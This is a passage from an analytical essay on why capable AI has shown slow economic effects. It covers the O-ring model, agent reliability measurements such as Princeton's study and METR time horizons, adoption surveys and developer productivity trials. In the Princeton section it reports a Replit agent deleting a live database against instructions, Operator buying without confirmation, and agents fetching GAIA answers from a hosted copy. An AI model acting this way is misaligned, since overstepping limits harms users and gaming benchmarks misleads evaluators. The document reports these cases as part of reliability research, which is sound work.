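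Cowen's most distinctive reason comes from the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the worst performer on a team can determine how well the team does. Suppose an AI analyst writes a report, a human manager acts on it, and the project succeeds only if both get it right. If the manager is right 80 percent of the time, improving the AI from 90 to 99 percent accuracy raises the success rate only from 72 to 79 percent. Cowen concludes that much of AI's extra intelligence will go to waste when it works with people.

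By the same arithmetic, removing the manager would raise the success rate to 99 percent, so companies have a reason to do it. The O-ring model therefore predicts small gains while people and AI work together, and a sudden large gain wherever AI can do the whole job. Whether growth stays slow depends on how many jobs still need people, either because laws or customers require them or because AI lacks the necessary abilities.

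Like Jones, Cowen points to the long steadiness of American growth, though he admits that he can't fully explain it. He thinks AI will spread faster than electricity did. An extra half point of annual growth would make the economy about 16 percent larger after 30 years than otherwise, which is valuable but much less than an industrial revolution. Cowen gave the same estimate in a keynote posted 16 months later in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). He is consistent in not changing the estimate as models improve, but this also means that we are unlikely to learn from better models whether he is wrong.

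### Telling slow diffusion from missing ability

Slow diffusion and missing ability both explain why capable models had earned little by 2025, but they lead to different predictions.

| Event | If slow diffusion is the main obstacle | If missing ability is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress stops | Effects keep growing for decades as firms reorganize | Effects level off once firms have automated what current models can do |
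| A new company builds everything around AI | It soon undercuts older rivals | It has much the same trouble and hires people |
| Owners of small, unregulated businesses try hard to use AI | They automate most of the work early | They still need people |
| A model learns on the job as well as a person | Use grows gradually | Use and revenue jump within a few years |

Patel's podcast is an example of the third row. He was an enthusiastic owner with no regulator and no old computer system to replace, and he still hired people. That supports missing ability as the explanation. But one podcast is very little evidence, and Greenblatt may be right that a better product would have been enough.

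Radiology seems to support slow diffusion. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Narayanan told the World Bank that forecasters expected the profession to grow for decades, and that nobody seemed to have identified a missing AI ability that explained this. Patel tells a story that suggests AI does lack an ability the work requires. A biologist at a dinner said that part of her job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel replies that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody will build a new training program for every small task in every job. Doing well on a standard set of scans may therefore not show that AI can do a radiologist's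 work.

Programming, where AI has spread fastest, does little to distinguish the two explanations. Programmers like new tools and face few regulations, so they would adopt AI early if slow diffusion were the obstacle. They would also adopt it early if missing abilities were the obstacle, because code is text that a computer can check.

The difference between these explanations matters most for timelines. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a model that appeared in 2032 and learned like a person would be an important invention, but most of its economic effects would come over the following decades. If Patel is right, those effects could arrive within a few years. His argument is closer to the older one about missing abilities, yet it implies an earlier date for the economic effects.

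## Early 2026: Reliability is measured separately from capability

Unreliability is another possible explanation, besides missing ability and slow diffusion, for why capable models had earned little by 2025. A model may do a job correctly on most attempts but fail too often for people to let it work unsupervised. Narayanan and Kapoor had listed this gap between capability and reliability among their reasons for expecting slow innovation, but until early 2026 the case for it rested mostly on anecdotes and a short calculation.

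### Seventy steps at 99 percent

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has just under a 50 percent chance of getting 70 steps right in a row, by the same arithmetic as the ten-step insurance example. TinyFish, in *the exponent borrows two things nobody has measured*, describes this as the calculation behind every estimate of whether an agent is ready for use. The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake.

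The result is worse when some steps are less reliable than others. If an agent always succeeds at 69 steps but succeeds at the remaining one only 30 percent of the time, it averages 99 percent per step but finishes only 30 percent of its tasks.

An agent with the same average error rate completes far more long tasks if its errors are concentrated in a few of them. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on nine tasks in ten, but misunderstands the tenth and gets one step in ten wrong. Its average accuracy is again 99 percent per step, yet it completes 90 percent of its tasks. We can therefore infer little about long tasks from an average error rate unless we also know how the errors are distributed.

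The agent's ability to recover from mistakes matters most. If it errs on one step in a hundred but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves lasting damage. Its chance of completing 70 steps rises to 93 percent, and it can take about 700 steps before its chance of success falls to half. If it repairs only half of its mistakes, its chance of completing 70 steps is 70 percent. Coding agents have an advantage because failed tests reveal errors and the agents can rewrite the code. An agent that wires money to the wrong person may notice at once and still be unable to get it back.

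Agents must already be recovering from some of their mistakes. They now finish software tasks that take a skilled person several hours, and much of that work is finding out why something broke. An agent that couldn't correct itself would need an extremely low error rate to finish such tasks. But researchers couldn't work out the extent of this recovery from the arithmetic, so they had to run the same agents on the same tasks many times.

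### The Princeton measurements

In February 2026, six Princeton researchers, including Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, released *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a preprint that measured AI agents' reliability separately from their capability. They borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers have to show that a system fails rarely, predictably and without disaster. The paper opens with agents that had done well in their makers' own tests and then failed in use. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without asking its user to confirm.

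Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way every time? | Success on repeated runs, the mix of actions, their order, and the resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Accuracy after tool failures, changes in data formats, and rewording of the instructions |
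| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without a violation, and severity of the violations |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks where it claims 80 percent confidence. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to the tasks it gets wrong. An agent that claimed 80 percent confidence on every task and succeeded on 80 percent of them would have perfect calibration but no discrimination.

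The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaved well 99 percent of the time and caused a catastrophe in the other 1 percent.

The Princeton group used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which must browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works for a simulated airline, where it talks to customers and changes bookings or issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the remaining 26.

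Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each instruction, made its tools fail with 20 percent probability, changed the names and formats in its data, and asked it after each attempt how confident it was. A language model then checked the records for violations, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity.

The preprint covered 14 models released over 18 months, and the version for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that summer covered 15 over 24 months. Both found that accuracy had risen a great deal and reliability only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. In *New Paper*, their announcement of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan said they hoped the findings would help explain why agents had affected the economy only gradually.

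### What improved and what did not

The agents were worst at repeating their successes. Many that could solve a task did not solve it every time. Across runs, they tended to choose similar kinds of actions but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

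Agents were more robust than the anecdotes suggest. When a tool failed, most retried or found another route, so their accuracy hardly changed. This is evidence that they can recover, though only from faults that they did not cause and that usually came with an error message. Rewording a request caused more trouble. Some agents that coped with a broken database connection did noticeably worse when a customer asked to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

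Calibration improved clearly in newer models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Violations became much less common on τ-bench, and most remaining violations had low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation.

Princeton continues to update the results in its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. By late November 2026 it had added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models, but nothing released after mid-2026. While preparing these results, the researchers discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers, and in many cases had gone straight to a website that hosted a copy. The researchers blocked such sites and removed the correct answers from a file that the agent could open. They report that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable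 on GAIA than the models they replaced.

The table below combines Princeton's results for Google's models with its results for GPT-5.5.

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |
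| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |

Whether these gains are small depends on the comparison. Reliability scores start high, partly because most agents are near the maximum for robustness, so they have little room to rise. It is fairer to compare how much of the remaining shortfall has been closed. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, the share of GAIA tasks the agent failed fell by half, while the gap between its reliability score and a perfect 1 shrank by less than a fifth, which supports the researchers' conclusion. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, however, both shortfalls fell by about half on τ-bench, so reliability kept pace with accuracy on the benchmark that more closely resembles a job.

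### Does accuracy bring reliability with it?

Across the 15 agents in Princeton's table, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This suggests that the two are more closely connected than Rabanser and colleagues imply when they describe their reliability metrics as independent of raw accuracy. If they were independent, a model could become much more capable without becoming more reliable, and skeptics could point to reliability as a second barrier after capability.

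Most of this comes from predictability, which has a correlation of about 0.93 with accuracy, compared with about 0.54 for consistency and about 0.31 for robustness. The two lower figures are very uncertain because there are only 15 agents, several from the same family.

Predictability rises with accuracy partly because of how the researchers score it. They square the difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), average over the tasks and subtract the result from 1. An agent that claims 90 percent confidence on every task scores 0.59 if it succeeds on half of them. A later version with the same confidence scores 0.91 if it succeeds on 90 percent, although its confidence still doesn't distinguish the tasks it completes from those it fails.

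The same thing can happen with calibration. An agent that always claimed to be certain would have a calibration score equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes very close to this, with a calibration score of 0.81 and an accuracy of 80.8 percent on τ-bench, and 0.79 and 79.2 percent on GAIA. Its discrimination scores are 0.52 and 0.57, where guessing would score 0.5. For this model, better calibration seems to reflect little more than better accuracy. GPT-5.5 was slightly less accurate on τ-bench, but Princeton gives it 0.89 for calibration and 0.72 for discrimination, so its confidence does help predict its mistakes.

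Consistency has a similar problem. The preprint's formula for outcome consistency, which Princeton's *Methodology* page sets out, was

consistency = 1 − s² / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of runs that succeeded on a task and s² is the sample variance of the results. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and any negative result becomes zero. For results that are either 1 or 0, the sample variance over five runs is always 1.25 times p(1 − p), because statisticians divide by one less than the number of runs when they estimate variance from a sample. Every task with mixed results therefore gets 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, which becomes zero. A task that the agent completed four times out of five contributed exactly as much as one it completed twice. Tasks on which all five runs agreed got 1.

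The metric was thus the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome. In Princeton's March results on τ-bench, one version of GPT-5.2 scored 0.538 (14 of 26 tasks) and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.423 (11 of 26).

Four readers told the researchers about the mistake, and the ICML version uses a different formula:

consistency = (2p − 1)².

With five runs, a unanimous task still scores 1, a task with one dissenting result scores 0.36, and a task split three to two scores 0.04. This gives the smooth scale the researchers intended, and they report that their general finding held. But both formulas still depend on accuracy. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time fails too rarely to lower the score on more than a few tasks. The table shows the lowest score that any distribution of failures could produce at each level of accuracy.

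| Accuracy over five runs | Lowest possible score, preprint formula | Lowest possible score, ICML formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Outcome consistency must approach 1 as accuracy approaches 100 percent, but it can also be high for an agent that nearly always fails. In Princeton's results, Claude 3 Haiku completed only 20.5 percent of its τ-bench runs but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency. The lowest score in the table of all agents, 0.55, went to an agent with 50.3 percent accuracy.

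Rabanser and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but think this matters little in practice because no current agent is near perfect on realistic tasks. They add that two agents with equal accuracy can still differ in ways that matter to a user. In their data, one agent with an accuracy of about 50 percent has an overall reliability of 0.80, while another with about 53 percent has 0.73. The second agent scores lower mainly because rewording, tool failures and changed formats disrupt it more and its confidence is less well calibrated.

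They also expect agents to stay well short of perfection because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. That is a good reason to keep measuring reliability, but it gives little reason to expect employers to keep waiting for it, because their work doesn't necessarily get harder too. The claims an insurer receives, for example, do not get harder every year. If an agent's accuracy on those claims rises from 80 percent to 99, that improvement will bring much of the consistency the insurer wants.

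### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures something closer to this rise over time. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The agent itself usually takes much less time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The group has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a result that a program can check. It pays professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

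ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. For GPT-4 this was about 4 minutes, and for GPT-5, in 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

The 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve. The left side of the formula is 0 at a success rate of 50 percent and about 1.39 at 80 percent, so the task length has to be halved 1.39/β times. If β is 0.6, that is 2.3 halvings, and the 80 percent horizon is about 20 percent of the 50 percent horizon. If β is 1, the 80 percent horizon is about 38 percent of the 50 percent horizon. The ratio depends only on β, and a flatter curve means a wider gap.

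METR's published figures show how wide the gap between capability and reliability can be. In early 2025 it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. In December 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long. In under a year, the 50 percent horizon had grown almost fivefold, while the 80 percent horizon had less than doubled.

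The estimates are imprecise, though. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, so its current estimates differ. The most recent model it has added, in May 2026, was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned then that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because too few are that long.

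### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for such curves in 2025. Suppose that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of success then falls by half over some fixed period, just as half of a radioactive sample decays within its half-life:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50 percent horizon. This is the 70-step calculation with minutes in place of steps, and it makes the same assumptions. An 80 percent chance of success requires t to be log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, of h. A 99 percent chance requires a task about one sixty-ninth as long.

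The constant-risk model therefore predicts 80 percent horizons of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR's figures were 15 and 27 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is close to the prediction, but Opus 4.5 falls far below it, so agents do worse on short tasks than a constant risk would imply from their performance on long ones.

The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. In an example from METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50 percent chance of success on every one of those tasks, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3 percent of the time.

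Such differences widen the gap between the two horizons even if Ord is right about each task. Suppose half of all tasks carry 25 times as much risk of failure per minute as the other half. Both halves follow the half-life model exactly, but across all tasks, the 80 percent horizon is about 0.20 times the 50 percent horizon instead of 0.32. The agent fails some short tasks because their risk per minute is high, and completes some very long ones because their risk is low.

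*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both a constant-risk curve and METR's curve to results on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The models ranked in nearly the same order under both curves, with horizons of similar size, so either curve can be used to rank models. Their predictions differ much more at 99 percent reliability, where there is little data.

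### The October 2026 reanalysis

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's data to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, based on which of 26 models solved it. They then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans.

Longer tasks are harder for AI over most of the range, but difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Allowing for this mainly changes the estimates for models of the GPT-4 era, moving some of those estimates outside METR's confidence intervals. The estimates for the strongest models barely change, and the statisticians do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

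Nguyen and Fithian's work weakens the apparent contrast between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. METR fits a separate slope, β, for each model, which gives each its own ratio between the two horizons. A simpler version, which a METR researcher had tried in March, gives all models the same slope and so the same ratio. Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions on tasks left out of the curve fitting, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures. If separate slopes make predictions worse, much of the difference between the two models' ratios, a quarter and a tenth, is probably noise. Both 80 percent horizons also lie in the flat stretch of the curve, where a slight change in an agent's success rate moves its horizon by many minutes. Jonas Moss had already argued in February that METR's 80 percent horizons were off by an order of magnitude.

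The reanalysis also supports the idea that most failures are concentrated in particular tasks. The simple curve with a shared slope predicts that all of a model's runs on a task will agree about 60 percent of the time, but they agreed 83 percent of the time. The Princeton results also support this, although the researchers emphasized inconsistency. GPT-5.2 completed 67.7 percent of its τ-bench runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, all five runs would have agreed on about 4 of the 26 tasks, but they agreed on 14.

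Given this distinction, the 80 percent horizon reflects ability as well as reliability. An agent that always completed four tasks in five and never completed the other would have an 80 percent success rate and perfect consistency. A large part of the gap between METR's two horizons comes from particular tasks that models lack the ability to do, and better models could remove that part by learning to do them, without any special work on reliability.

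### A barrier or a delay

The evidence so far suggests that reliability mostly follows capability after a delay. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50 percent horizon, because the trends at 50 and 80 percent have been similar. If so, we can estimate the delay from how quickly horizons double. METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months, but for models since 2024 it is closer to four months. The table starts from an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours. The third column uses METR's curve with β set to 0.6, and the last two show how long it would take until the agent's successors can do 16-hour tasks at the stated success rate on that curve.

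| Success rate | Longest task, half-life model | Longest task, METR's curve | Wait if horizons double every 4 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 9 months | 16 months |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 76 minutes | 15 months | 26 months |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 20 seconds | 3.8 years | 6.7 years |

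The bottom rows of the table are guesses, because no one has measured horizons at those success rates. METR has not tried, since it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would ruin the result. Still, the table suggests that for most office work, the reliability argument is a reason to add a few years to a forecast. It can't by itself justify expecting transformative AI to be decades away, unless progress slows or the gap widens.

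Stricter standards mean longer delays. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. If an agent could fail on at most one task in a billion, the same calculation would give a wait of 10 to 20 years. No one should take this extrapolation literally, but it explains why people who think about aircraft or nuclear reactors may find the reliability argument much stronger than people who think about spreadsheets do.

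METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes real jobs hard. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and the people timed on them were new to them, as a freelancer would be. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Ordinary work also depends on judgment, which METR examined separately in November 2026. Nguyen and Fithian cite another 2026 study, covering a broad range of economically relevant tasks, in which the time a task takes people poorly predicted whether AI would succeed at it. The delay could therefore be longer outside software, or harder to predict.

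Discrimination is the best candidate for a barrier that better accuracy won't remove. Suppose the insurance agent now settles 90 percent of claims correctly. If its confidence doesn't help show which claims it got wrong, an adjuster has to review every file, and the cost stays at $43 per claim, which is more than the insurer would pay for a human adjuster alone. If, at the same accuracy, the agent can pick out a fifth of the claims that contains nearly all of its mistakes, the adjuster reviews only those, and the average cost falls to $19, less than half the cost of a human adjuster alone.

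This is the skill that has improved least on GAIA, so the Princeton group has identified a real obstacle, even if its overall score exaggerates how separate reliability is from ability. It is uncertain how long the obstacle will last. Rabanser and colleagues think that calibration and safety may have improved because AI companies trained for them, and that the companies may not yet have worked as hard on discrimination. GPT-5.5's result on τ-bench suggests that progress is possible.

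The reliability a job requires also depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely adopted AI assistants while the assistants were still unreliable, because a programmer reads the code before using it. A customer-service agent that issues refunds on its own has nobody to catch its errors. Many jobs could move gradually from having a person check the AI's work to letting the AI act alone, as the insurer does when it stops reviewing small claims.

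An AI agent also doesn't have to be perfect to replace a person, because people are unreliable too. METR had no usable human completion times for 29 percent of its tasks, in some cases because too few of the professionals it hired had succeeded. An insurer already budgets for its adjusters' mistakes, and it can let the agent work alone once the agent's mistakes cost less than theirs, if the law allows it and someone will accept the liability.

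## 2025 and 2026: What adoption, cost and productivity figures show

If many employers already let AI agents work unsupervised, surveys of AI use would show it, and profits, employment and national output eventually would too. By late 2026, the surveys showed widespread but shallow use, with little effect on profits or total employment. Slow adoption and missing abilities would both produce that result, so most of these figures don't distinguish between the two explanations. The more informative figures come from settings where people could easily use AI if it worked well enough.

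### How many businesses and workers use AI

The Census Bureau regularly asks a national sample of American businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks. Until November 2025 the question covered only use in "producing goods or services", but it now covers any business function, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Dror Poleg, who charts the results, warns that the jump in reported use between the two versions is not all growth.

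Under the old question, AI use grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). Under the new question, the share of businesses using AI was between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In December 2026, Fortune reported that the share had reached about a quarter.

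This count gives a dry cleaner the same weight as a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the answers by number of employees and reports that the 18 percent of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 employed 32 percent of workers. Surveys of individuals give higher figures. Allen cites one from November 2025 in which about 41 percent of people used generative AI for work. Some of them probably used it at companies whose managers would have told the Census Bureau that the company did not use AI.

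Businesses have become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared what firms expected with what they reported six months later. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025 just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. If firms that wanted AI were running into serious obstacles, they would probably keep missing their plans. Most firms that don't use AI seem to have no plans to start, perhaps because they don't see what it would do for them. But a firm counts as a user if it used AI for almost anything in the previous two weeks, so we can't learn much from these figures about how hard it is to rebuild a department around AI.

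Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their jobs. The table combines its results for August 2025, February 2026 and August 2026.

| How often employees use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |

The top row overstates how established AI is, because it includes people who used a chatbot only a few times all year. Daily use is a better sign that AI has become part of a job. It rose by six percentage points, or 60 percent, in a year, but one year of data is too little to tell which rate of growth would continue. If daily use kept rising by six points a year, half of employees would use AI daily by about 2032. If it kept growing by 60 percent a year, half would do so by early 2029.

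By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, which has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that the internet had reached about 20 percent two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer about 20 percent after three years. But the productivity boom that economists attribute to computers began only in the mid-1990s, some 14 years after IBM's first personal computer. Counted from 2022, the same delay would put AI's boom in about 2036, and half the delay would put it in about 2029. These dates are not forecasts, but they show that AI could spread twice as fast as computers did and still take years to affect growth.

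None of these figures can show whether adoption is slow because AI lacks the necessary abilities or for other reasons. An accountant who uses AI only once a month might work for a firm that forbids using it on client files, or might have found that it makes mistakes on them.

### Personal gains without company profits

In *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), by the consulting firm McKinsey, eight in ten respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity. But only 37 percent of organizations reported that AI had made any positive contribution to earnings before interest and taxes (roughly operating profit). A McKinsey partner quoted by ITPro called that share essentially flat from the year before. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of companies that said they were scaling AI across the business rose from 38 to 44 percent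 over the same year.

Time an employee saves doesn't automatically become profit. Suppose an analyst finishes a report in four hours instead of five. The company gains only if the analyst uses the spare hour for something it can sell, or if it eventually pays for fewer hours. Even if the company cuts its costs, its competitors may do the same and force it to pass the savings on to customers. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* similarly finds that the benefits appear in individual tasks more than in how whole workplaces run.

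Narayanan and Kapoor would expect flat profits because companies have not yet reorganized. Patel would expect them too, because AI that helps with parts of a job still leaves a person to do the rest. The survey's comparison of large and smaller organizations is more useful, because smaller ones should be ahead if bureaucracy is the main obstacle, and they are behind. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the share of large organizations scaling AI agents in at least one function rose from 27 to 40 percent, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22 percent. The Census Bureau also finds more use in large firms.

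This counts against the idea that stodgy management holds AI back, although McKinsey counts any company with less than $1 billion in annual revenue as small, and many such companies have plenty of bureaucracy. The pattern fits the idea that agents need a lot of expensive setup, since a large company can spread the cost over many more tasks. Patel would say that a worker who needs that much setup lacks an important ability.

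### The METR developer trial

The personal gains in these surveys are people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. The best evidence of this is METR's randomized trial of experienced programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large, well-known open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor,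 a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All the developers recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including any changes reviewers asked for.

Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39 percent reduction and machine learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

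Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own code and the low reliability of the AI's suggestions. They warn that the result does not show that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would slow the same people down. The 95 percent confidence interval was also wide, from 2 to 39 percent slower.

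Slow adoption can't explain this result, because the developers had the tools, basic training and complete freedom to use them. The result is therefore evidence that the models of early 2025 lacked something this work needed. Inexperience may also have contributed, since only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. The developers also misjudged how AI affected their work. This matters even more for the surveys, because some of the 80 percent of McKinsey's respondents who say AI makes them more productive may be just as mistaken.

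### Why METR's estimate changed

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the original trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

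METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helped. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

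Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has 20 ordinary two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 5 percent, and one 20-hour task that AI would cut to 2 hours. AI reduces the total from 60 hours to 40, a saving of a third. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of only 5 percent.

The time AI saved also varied among the tasks that developers did submit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, estimates that AI saved 6 percent of developers' time overall and 12 percent on tasks where they had expected it to help a lot. So by late 2025 developers had some idea of where AI helped, even if they overestimated how much.

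The ten developers who returned from the original trial are the most informative part of the new one, although the sample is very small. They did the same kind of work as before and already had access to AI in the original trial, so wider adoption can't explain their improvement. The likely causes are better models and more practice. Their improvement is what one would expect if the models' limited abilities had been the main obstacle.

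METR has since tried two other methods. In a spring survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimates of added value were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. The two differ because AI encourages people to do things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher may build an elaborate chart of results in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need the chart. Value matters more than speed for economic growth, so accurate reports of huge speed gains can still exaggerate AI's importance. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

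The other method compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours to make the same machine learning program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot on a single task, and it didn't measure the gain over working without AI. But all participants had already adopted AI, so the result directly shows an improvement in ability.

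### Tests of paid remote work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures what AI agents can do, regardless of how widely they are adopted, by giving an agent a whole freelance job and checking whether a client would accept the result. The researchers collected 240 past projects, some bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork and others found online, including animated advertisements, architectural drawings, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large jobs raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

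The agent gets the client's instructions and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The score is the share of projects where most of the judges say the agent did at least as well as the professional. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent.

Many of the failures were basic. The judges found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' work, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. One agent submitted an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, and in another project a house's appearance changed from one picture to the next. The agents did best at sound editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts. They also tended to succeed on cheaper projects. The best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects, which made up only 1.2 percent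 of the total value.

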